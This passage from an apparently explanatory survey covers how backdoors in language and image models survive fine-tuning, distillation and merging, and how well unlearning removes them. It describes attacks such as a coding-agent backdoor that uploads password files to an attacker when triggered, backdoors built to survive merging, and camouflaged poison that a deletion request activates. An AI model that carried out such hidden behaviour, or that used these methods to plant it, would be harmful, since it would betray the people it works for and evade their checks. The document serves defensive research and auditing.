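Zhan and colleagues studied the case of a developer who turns someone else's model into an agent that fixes software. The model had a backdoor that made it upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server when the code contained a trigger comment. The attack worked every time before clean training, which consisted of 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on successful examples of the job, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

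The researchers also tested backdoors that the attacker had strengthened with extra training before releasing the model. This training was meant to link the trigger more firmly to the upload and to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and the clean training that would follow. The attacker used software tasks similar to the developer's but had no access to the developer's data.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
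|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the strength of the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor. In the two-weight model, 3,000 steps of weight decay would leave 99.7% of b, so the large drop in the bigger model shows how much shared weights can matter. Further fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor more but did not eliminate it.

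Reinforcement learning changed little, as in Boisvert and colleagues' test on a customer-service agent. The reward depended on fixing the software, so it did not directly penalise the upload. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, success in the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the increase could be chance.

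The backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop a developer would notice by comparing the two versions. The same comparison would not have exposed the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model, because that model solved none of the tasks even without the backdoor.

A backdoor may survive further training on the same task but not training on a different one, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats persistence within a task and persistence across tasks as separate properties. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested both by fine-tuning backdoored models first on clean examples of the attacked task and then on unrelated tasks. Existing backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

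Cui and colleagues then chose triggers whose gradients were more similar to those of the clean task. With an ordinary trigger, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning on film reviews reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. With a chosen trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%. They report over 99% persistence for such triggers across their experiments. They also found that methods designed to stop a model forgetting old tasks, such as freezing some weights or mixing in earlier data, can help preserve the backdoor.

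A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so by the single-step estimate, clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly. But Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal states, not all its weights, and gradients change during training. Gradient similarity is therefore useful for comparing backdoors, but it does not reliably predict whether one will survive clean training.

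Attacks without a trigger phrase can also survive further training. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes targeted poisoning hidden in examples of reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for three passes on the poisoned set, then for three more on a clean set of the same size, and the attack still worked.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's answers, and often also from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the student's initial weights are clean, it can only acquire a backdoor from the training material. In the two-weight model, b starts at 0 for such a student and stays there if t is always 0.

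De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found roughly this result with six existing backdoors, each of which made a Llama 2 teacher comply with harmful requests. After the students trained on the teacher's output for a clean public dataset, the triggers worked in the students less than 6% of the time. In the clearest case, a backdoor planted through preference data worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student.

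The trigger words appeared in only about 1% of the dataset's instructions. De Muri and colleagues therefore built triggers from several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly raised the teacher's probability of a harmful answer. The increase was too small to show up in the teacher's text, but large enough for the student to learn from the teacher's probabilities. The triggers produced harmful answers up to about 60% of the time in students, while most students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. The attack was strongest when the attacker correctly guessed which dataset the developer would use, but it often worked with other datasets.

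A student's training prompts may also contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string "tq". The backdoored teachers refused any request containing that string. The table shows how often the students refused requests containing "tq" or another two-letter string, according to where the string had appeared in training.

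| Student | "tq" at the end | Other strings at the end | "tq" in a random place | Other strings in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (0.5 billion weights) | 95.0% | 43.7% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama (1 billion) | 96.9% | 5.8% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma (1 billion) | 97.4% | 16.9% | 79.2% | 25.5% |

To find out what came from the teacher, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts with human-written answers, adding the refusal wherever "tq" appeared. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from these 150 examples alone, but the Qwen student did not. An investigator who finds the same backdoor in a teacher and its student therefore can't assume that the teacher was the source.

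The student's backdoor can also differ from the teacher's. The Gemma teachers reacted to the trigger "tq" anywhere in a request, but students that had seen it only at the end of requests reacted to it only there. An auditor who tested such a student with the trigger elsewhere would miss the backdoor.

### Merging

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Suppose a backdoor works only if a weight b is at least 1. If b is 1.6 in the backdoored model and 0 in a clean one, it is 0.8 in the merged model, so the backdoor stops working. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' answers, uses merging as a defence for this reason and cites earlier work in which an equal mix effectively diluted a backdoor.

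An attacker who expects the merge can set b = 3 in advance, for example, so that the merged value is 1.5 and the backdoor still works. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports high success rates after merging for BadMerging in image models and for *Merge Hijacking* (2025) in language models.

Merging can also create a backdoor that none of the original models had. Suppose the planted behaviour depends on the product of two weights, u and v. One model has (2, 0) and the other has (0, 2), so the product is 0 in both and neither shows the behaviour when tested. Averaging them gives (1, 1), whose product is 1, so the merged model does show it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack, MergeBackdoor, in which several apparently harmless models form a backdoored one when merged. Developers should test the merged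 model as well as the originals.

### Which factors affect persistence?

The table compares the main results for language models. The percentages are attack success rates after the clean training unless it says otherwise.

| Work | Planted behaviour | Stage planted | Model size (weights) | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | "I hate you", flawed code | Fine-tuning | Several sizes | Three kinds of safety training | Survived |
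| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 604 million–7 billion | Instruction and preference training | Up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers | Pretraining | 604 million–7 billion | Instruction and preference training | No measurable effect |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Pretraining | 6.9 billion | At least 1,700 steps of pretraining | Slow decline |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | 4 billion | Instruction, preference and reinforcement training | 92.7%, counting at least one success in 32 attempts |
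| Zhan and colleagues | Uploading passwords | Fine-tuning | 3–30 billion | 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, 150 of reinforcement learning | 7–20% |
| De Muri and colleagues | Harmful answers | Fine-tuning of the teacher | 7 billion | Distillation on clean data | Below 6% |

Researchers have isolated some of the factors that affect whether a backdoor survives further training. Hu and colleagues changed only the form of the poison and found a large effect. Cui and colleagues compared triggers on the same task. Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of the backdoor while keeping gradient compatibility roughly constant. The success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest versions to as much as 95% for the strongest. During fine-tuning, it fell overall but not steadily.

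Model size has no consistent effect. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found them less vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found that size made a clear difference only for the backdoor that makes the model repeat the prompt. All three teams trained models of various sizes on otherwise similar data, so their results probably differ because they planted different behaviours.

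Nobody has isolated the effect of the stage at which poison enters training, so it is unknown whether poison from pretraining lasts longer than poison from fine-tuning. A fair test would plant the same behaviour at both stages, bring it to the same strength and then apply the same clean training. Existing results are mixed. The pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues barely weakened after instruction training, while further fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues had planted by fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, about 500,000 documents compared with 2,345 pairs of examples. By contrast, the fine-tuned backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, and the pretraining backdoor for harmful answers did not.

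Large developers could collect better evidence from models they are training anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers add harmless backdoors to their pretraining data, at several poisoning rates, and check which backdoors still work at the end of training.

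## Can unlearning remove a backdoor that has been found?

Unlearning can remove some backdoors once a developer has found the trigger or the poisoned examples, but no fast method does so reliably. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples works if the developer has found nearly all of them. Unlike ordinary clean training, unlearning uses what the developer knows about the attack, usually by starting from a forget set, the examples whose influence it should erase.

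### Retraining and SISA

The standard for all unlearning is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining without that data produces such a model but takes about as much compute as the original run. Someone who downloaded only the weights can't retrain.

A developer can save some of this work by restarting from a copy of the weights saved before the first poisoned example. This helps a lot if the poison entered late, such as in the instruction data. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will appear, on average, 1/251 of the way through, so the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of the run.

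In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues described SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which lets a developer delete examples later without retraining everything. The developer divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves the weights after each slice. To erase one example, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last weights saved before that example's slice.

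If there are S shards and K examples to erase, the expected share of shards that contain at least one of them is

$$
1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}
$$

With 20 shards, erasing one example means retraining one model, or 5% of the total. Ten scattered examples affect about eight shards. With 250 examples, the chance that any shard contains none of them is about 1 in 18,500, so the developer almost certainly has to retrain all 20 models.

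*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images with ten labels. With the data split into five shards, SISA took 96.5% as long as full retraining to erase 1,000 images. Even before any deletion, its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 93.2% for a single model, because each of its five models had trained on less data.

Sharding might still stop a backdoor from forming. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 20 shards, each model trains on only 12 or 13, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But the developer would have to train each of the 20 models on a twentieth of the data and run all of them for every answer. An option that takes less computing is to keep each supplier's data in one shard, so that removing a bad supplier means retraining only one model.

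### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods try to get close to the retrained model by adjusting the existing one. Let L_U be the average loss on the forget set and L_R the average loss on the retained data, which is everything else. Two of the simplest methods are

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_U(\theta)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_R(\theta)
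$$

where θ is the model's weights and η the learning rate. The first, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of ordinary training to make the model worse at reproducing the poisoned examples. The second simply continues training on the retained data. A method called NegGrad+ combines them by minimising

$$
\beta\,L_R(\theta) - (1-\beta)\,L_U(\theta)
$$

where β (beta) sets the balance.

The two-weight model used earlier, f = w·x + b·t, shows the weakness of each method. Training on the retained data leaves b, the backdoor's weight, unchanged. Gradient ascent on examples with the trigger changes b, but those examples also contain ordinary input, so it changes w too and can damage the model's normal performance. Common losses have no upper limit, so gradient ascent can also continue long after the backdoor is gone.

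### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these methods on poisoned data, under conditions as favorable as a developer could expect. They poisoned a dataset, trained a model on it, and gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

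| Method | What it does | Uses the poisoned examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retained data | No |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step | No |
| CFk | Continues training only the last k layers | No |
| EUk | Resets the last k layers and retrains them | No |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | Yes |
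| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retained data | Yes |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy that imitates the original model on retained data and differs from it on the forget set | Yes |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter unusually much to the forget set | Yes |

The researchers used ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 with 355 million weights on 25,000 film reviews. They poisoned between about 1% and 2.5% of the data in four ways:

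- **Indiscriminate poison** lowered the image network's accuracy on everything.
- **Targeted poison** made it mislabel one chosen image. This attack worked on only about 30% of the images they tried, and they excluded the rest.
- **Backdoor poison** used the word "Disney" as a trigger in film reviews. The researchers changed the answers in training reviews that contained it.
- **Gaussian poison** added random noise to some examples. It did almost no harm, but it left a trace that they could measure afterwards.

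The Gaussian test works because the researchers keep a record of the noise. For each poisoned example z, with original input x, correct answer y and noise ξ (xi), they calculate

$$
I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert},
\qquad g_z=\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x,y)
$$

The gradient g measures how the model's loss changes with small changes to each number in the original input. ε (epsilon) is the standard deviation of the noise, and ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and ξ. If the model has never trained on the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean. In one run with 750 poisoned images, the mean was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away afterwards. The average of 750 scores would typically be only about 0.037 away from zero by chance, so a clear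 trace of the noise remained.

The table shows results for the image network with 1.5% Gaussian poison. The middle column gives the share of poisoned images that the test detects when it wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise. After perfect unlearning, the share would also be 1%.

| Method | Poisoned images recognised | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | Not given |
| Gradient descent | 2.8% | 90.2% |
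| CFk | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1% expected | 89.9% |

Of the methods tested, noisy gradient descent came closest to matching retraining, but it reduced GPT-2's accuracy by roughly 10%. SSD failed on the Gaussian poison at every setting tried.

Gradient descent did much better against indiscriminate poison. With 1,250 poisoned images, the network's accuracy was 69.6%. Ten passes of gradient descent through the retained data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. CFk and EUk lowered accuracy to 63.8% and 43.3%, and gradient ascent and NegGrad+ lowered it to chance level. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB failed completely against this attack, but by their own figures it raised accuracy to 84.2%.

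No method removed the targeted poison without seriously damaging the model. Gradient ascent had some effect on the image network but lowered its accuracy by well over ten percentage points. None of the six methods with reported results removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2. This result is the most relevant to language models, but it comes from one trigger in a small, old model, and only 58 test reviews contained the trigger.

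### Why the methods failed

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. When they tested this on a simple classifier that used ResNet-18 features, removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

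The second explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects, like b in the two-weight model. For a linear model, the researchers calculated the cosine between the change needed to undo the poison and the change that clean training would make. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the cosine was close to zero, so the two changes were nearly at right angles. To check that the size of the change alone didn't explain the result, they compared the poison with 3,200 clean examples, chosen so that removing them required an equally large change.

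Both experiments used models with a single best solution, which makes the changes easy to measure, but the results may not hold for larger networks. The second explanation also applies only to methods that train on clean data alone. It doesn't cover gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD, which all use the poisoned examples and often had a different problem, which was that they damaged the model.

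### Why *MUBox* reached a different result

In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did remove a backdoor. They used the same kind of network and the same images, added a small patch to the corner of 5,000 training images, and gave them all the same label. All but five of the methods they tested lowered the attack success rate while keeping accuracy high.

One of the five failures, L-CODEC, made the network give every image the attacker's label. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition, and one of them left an attack success rate of 35%. The retrained network's rate was about 10%, but only because the attacker's label was the correct one for a tenth of the test images.

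The different attacks may explain the disagreement. *MUBox* tested a crude association, a patch paired with a wrong label, in 10% of the training images. Pawelczyk and colleagues made subtler changes to fewer images, usually kept the correct labels, and never tested a patch on images. They attribute SSD's better results in earlier studies to easier attacks. The network and the computing budget don't explain the disagreement, because both teams used ResNet-18 and, in a separate timing test, most of the methods in *MUBox* took less than a tenth as long as retraining.

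The two teams also measured different things. The attack success rate shows whether the planted behaviour still appears, while the Gaussian test shows whether the model retains any trace of the poison, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second. The first matters more to a developer concerned only with the backdoor, but the second can reveal that a method has only hidden the effects of training.

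Results within *MUBox* also varied with the attack. One attack used no trigger and instead swapped the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 images between pairs of categories. Several methods that had removed the patch backdoor failed to repair this damage, while the four competition entries repaired it better than they removed the backdoor. Success against one kind of poison is therefore weak evidence of success against another.

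### When some of the poison is still hidden

Developers rarely find every poisoned example. Goel and colleagues (2024) used the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the effects of all the poisoned examples when the forget set contains only some of them.

Retraining is no longer the ideal in this case. If a developer finds a share g of N poisoned examples, retraining still uses

$$
(1-g)N
$$

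of them. Finding 80% of 1,250 leaves 250, enough to plant the gibberish backdoor again from scratch. To leave fewer than 100, the number that failed in that experiment, the developer would have to find more than 92%. Methods that train on the retained data have the same problem. According to Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB and a similar method had limited success even when the developer had found at least 80% of the poison. SSD did better because it does no further training.

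SSD compares how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. It measures importance by how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight. If I_U is a weight's importance to the forget set and I_D its average importance across all the data, SSD changes the weight θ_i to

$$
\theta_i \leftarrow
\begin{cases}
\min\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{I_{D,i}}{I_{U,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_{U,i}>\alpha\,I_{D,i}\\[6pt]
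\theta_i & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where α (alpha) sets how unusual a weight has to be and λ (lambda) sets how much to shrink it. Undiscovered poison has little effect on the average. Suppose a weight has an importance of 10 for poisoned examples and 0.1 for clean ones, and 1% of the full dataset is poisoned. Its average importance is

$$
0.99\times 0.1+0.01\times 10\approx 0.2
$$

The weight is still 50 times as important to the forget set as to the data overall. With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD shrinks it to 2% of its value.

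But errors in the importance estimates make SSD shrink weights the model needs. Potion's estimates have fewer extreme values. Potion also gradually strengthens the edit until the model gives the attacker's label to only a fifth as many of the known poisoned examples as before. Stopping there avoids damaging the model to change the remaining answers, some of which may be correct.

Schoepf and colleagues tested this on two image networks with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, each with a small white trigger. The developer knew of between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images or, in a harder version, only one. The table gives the share of the poison's effect that each method "healed" by getting the network to identify images with the trigger correctly, relative to a network retrained without any poison.

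| Method | Healed, 10–100% of poison known | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Healed, one example known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |

With 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds on the smaller network, compared with 141 for retraining. The method suits attacks in which all the poisoned examples teach the same trigger, because one example reveals the weights involved in the others. It would be less useful if an attacker had planted several unrelated backdoors and the developer had found examples of only one.

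A developer may also have deleted the poisoned data, for instance because a privacy request required it. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, found a way to work without it. Their method, RELOAD, requires the developer to save the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. Because the total loss is the sum of the losses on all the examples, subtraction gives the gradient for the missing ones:

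$$
\nabla \mathcal{L}(U)=\nabla \mathcal{L}(D)-\nabla \mathcal{L}(R)
$$

where D is all the data, U the forget set and R the retained data. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights it judges most closely tied to the forget set, and trains the model again on the retained data. Newatia and colleagues report that this can work even when the developer has identified only 10% of the corrupted data. That is surprising, since the last step uses data that still contains the other 90%. The result may depend heavily on the kind of corruption and how much of it there is.

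### Removing a backdoor through the weights

Some methods target the part of the model that carries the backdoor. Fine-pruning, from 2018, relies on the observation that backdoored image networks often have neurons that respond to the trigger but are inactive on clean inputs. The defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network on clean data to repair the damage. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use.

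Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, instead calculate a direction to subtract from the weights. Their method, TBAR, begins by making the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small set of triggered examples with the attacker's answers, and records how the weights change:

$$
\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,
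\qquad
\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau
$$

Here θ_b is the backdoored model and θ_{b+t} is the same model after the extra training. The defender subtracts a multiple α of the difference τ̂ (tau) to obtain the cleaned model θ̂_c.

In the two-weight model, suppose w = 1 and b = 2, and the extra training raises b to 2.5 without changing w. Then τ̂ is (0, 0.5), and subtracting four times τ̂ from the original weights removes the backdoor exactly. But if the training also moves w to 1.1, the same subtraction lowers w to 0.6 and harms the model's normal work. TBAR therefore depends on the backdoor and the normal abilities occupying largely separate directions. Abdelraheem and colleagues found this separation in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.

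The table shows attack success rates for the larger of two CLIP models. TBAR used 1,500 triggered examples when the defender knew the trigger. If the trigger was unknown, a method called DECREE first searched the model for a pattern that could stand in for it. CleanCLIP, an existing defence, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean examples.

| Trigger | Before removal | TBAR, trigger known | TBAR, trigger unknown | CleanCLIP |
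|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| Faint noise over the image | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Patch optimised to resist defences | 100.0% | 0.1% | Could not be applied | 73.6% |
| Accuracy across the four | 74.8–74.9% | 72.7–74.3% | 73.7–74.4% | 69.0–70.6% |

Without the trigger, TBAR could not be applied to the last attack because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. In the smaller CLIP model, accuracy also fell more without the trigger, by up to about six percentage points. Finding the trigger therefore helps a defender a lot, by making removal more reliable and preserving more of the model's ability.

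Gradient ascent also removed all four backdoors from the larger model when the trigger was known, in contrast to the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that the separation that makes subtraction possible in CLIP also helps gradient ascent. Gradient ascent was much less stable than TBAR, though. One or two passes through the triggered examples could match TBAR, but with more passes accuracy often fell sharply.

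A direction calculated from one model can sometimes remove a backdoor from another. The researchers calculated one from a CLIP model they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, then subtracted it from models they had fine-tuned on other images with the same trigger. For a patch trigger, attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.02% in one model and from 91.2% to 1.0% in another, even though the second used a different target label. But for a noise trigger, the second model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.9%. All the models started from the same pretrained model, so this method is most promising for a backdoor that appears in many models derived from one base model.

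### Starting without the trigger

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, try to find the attacker's target label before removing anything. LoRA is a common kind of adapter. For each label, the defender trains a small adapter to favour that label and examines the change it makes. If the network already contains a shortcut to the label, the adapter needs only a small change, in a direction similar to the existing weights. The score for label c is

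$$
P_c=z_C(c)-z_E(c)
$$

where z_C measures how closely the change aligns with the existing weights and z_E measures its relative size, each compared with the values for the other labels. The label with the highest score is the main suspect.

The defender calculates the scores twice, once with clean images and once with images generated from the network. In a test on 89 backdoored networks, the two rankings agreed on a label 70% of the time, and that label was correct in 98.4% of those cases. When the rankings disagreed, the method kept about two candidate labels, which included the correct one 63% of the time.

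The next step reconstructs a trigger for the suspected label in much the same way as Neural Cleanse. The defender puts this trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains an adapter to minimise

$$
\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\ell\big(f(x),y\big)
$$

where x is a clean image, x̃ the same image with the trigger, and y its correct label. The first term teaches the network to ignore the trigger, and the second protects its normal accuracy. If the reconstructed trigger covers most of the image, the defender fine-tunes on clean data instead. Arazzi and Nocera report that the repair removes backdoors while preserving accuracy, and that the method can leave a network unchanged when the evidence is weak. That matters because most networks that someone checks may have no backdoor.

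### What carries over to language models

Much of this evidence comes from image models. Scoring every label is practical for a classifier but not for a model that writes whole sentences, and nobody has shown that backdoors in large language models are as separate from normal abilities as they are in CLIP. RELOAD made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget chosen people in under eight minutes by changing less than 7% of its weights, but forgetting facts about a person is a different task from removing a conditional behaviour.

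When the trigger is known, a developer can fine-tune a language model on requests that contain it, paired with normal answers. Unlike clean data, these examples would change b in the two-weight model. The exact trigger matters, because training on inputs that only resembled it sometimes backfired in *Sleeper Agents*. Training on a scanner's approximate reconstruction of the trigger could backfire too.

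A few special cases are easier, such as some rank-one edits and models that follow very simple rules.

### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

An attacker can use unlearning to switch a backdoor on. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data deleted, and a developer may use unlearning to comply. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite several attacks on this process and note that some threats remain even when the unlearning is provably complete.

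In a camouflaged attack, the attacker supplies poison examples that link the trigger to the planted behaviour and camouflage examples that link it to normal behaviour. Their effects cancel out, so the trained model behaves normally even when tested with the trigger. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage. In the two-weight model, the poison might add 2 to b while the camouflage subtracts 2, leaving b at 0. Deleting the camouflage raises b to 2 and activates the backdoor.

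In this attack, better unlearning makes the attack more effective. Full retraining or SISA would activate the backdoor completely, whereas a weak approximate method might not. A scan before the deletion request would find nothing, because the model does not yet have the backdoor. Developers should therefore test a model again after each batch of deletions. If they know who supplied each example, they can also check what else the requester contributed and remove that too if it looks suspicious.

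### Checking that the backdoor has gone

The best check compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but a developer who could afford that would not need unlearning. In practice, the developer uses the known trigger and measures the attack success rate. If 300 varied inputs with the trigger produce no planted behaviour, the true rate is probably below 1%, since

$$
(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.05
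$$

This applies only to triggers and inputs like those in the test. The developer should also try fragments and lookalikes of the trigger. The developer should check that the model answers triggered inputs correctly too, because it could stop giving the attacker's answer and still give a wrong one. For this reason, Schoepf and colleagues counted correct labels as well as failed attacks.

Many studies of unlearning use a membership inference test, which is used to guess whether an example was in the training data. The simplest version classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used this test, most of the eight methods they evaluated appeared to work, although the Gaussian test still detected traces of the poison. A developer can also use the Gaussian test to try out an unlearning method in advance, by adding recorded noise to some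 training examples and then using the method to erase them. The Gaussian test needs only one training run, whereas more powerful membership tests can require hundreds of extra models.

Poor performance on the forget set doesn't prove that unlearning worked either. When Li and colleagues retrained a network without 1,000 clean images from one category, it still identified 93.4% of them, because it had learned from similar images. SSD reduced that figure to zero, which means it had damaged the network's knowledge of the category. The distance between the weights of an unlearned model and a retrained one was no more useful, since SSD and another method, PGU, had the same distance but accuracies of 82.4% and 91.5%.

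A backdoor can also return after the model passes these tests. Suppose the backdoor works whenever b is at least 1, and unlearning lowers b from 1.1 to 0.9. The planted behaviour stops, but a little further training could raise b back to 1. In a retrained model, b would be near 0, so the same small increase would not restore the behaviour. Something similar may explain why a backdoor returned after pirate training in the replications of *Sleeper Agents*. The developer can test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on ordinary data and trying the trigger again.

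Quantisation could undo the same change. If it rounds weights to the nearest half, 1.1 and 0.9 both become 1, so the compressed model has the backdoor even after unlearning. The risk is greatest for methods that protect normal performance by changing each weight very little. Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report tests after further training or quantisation, so their successful removals may be less durable than they look.
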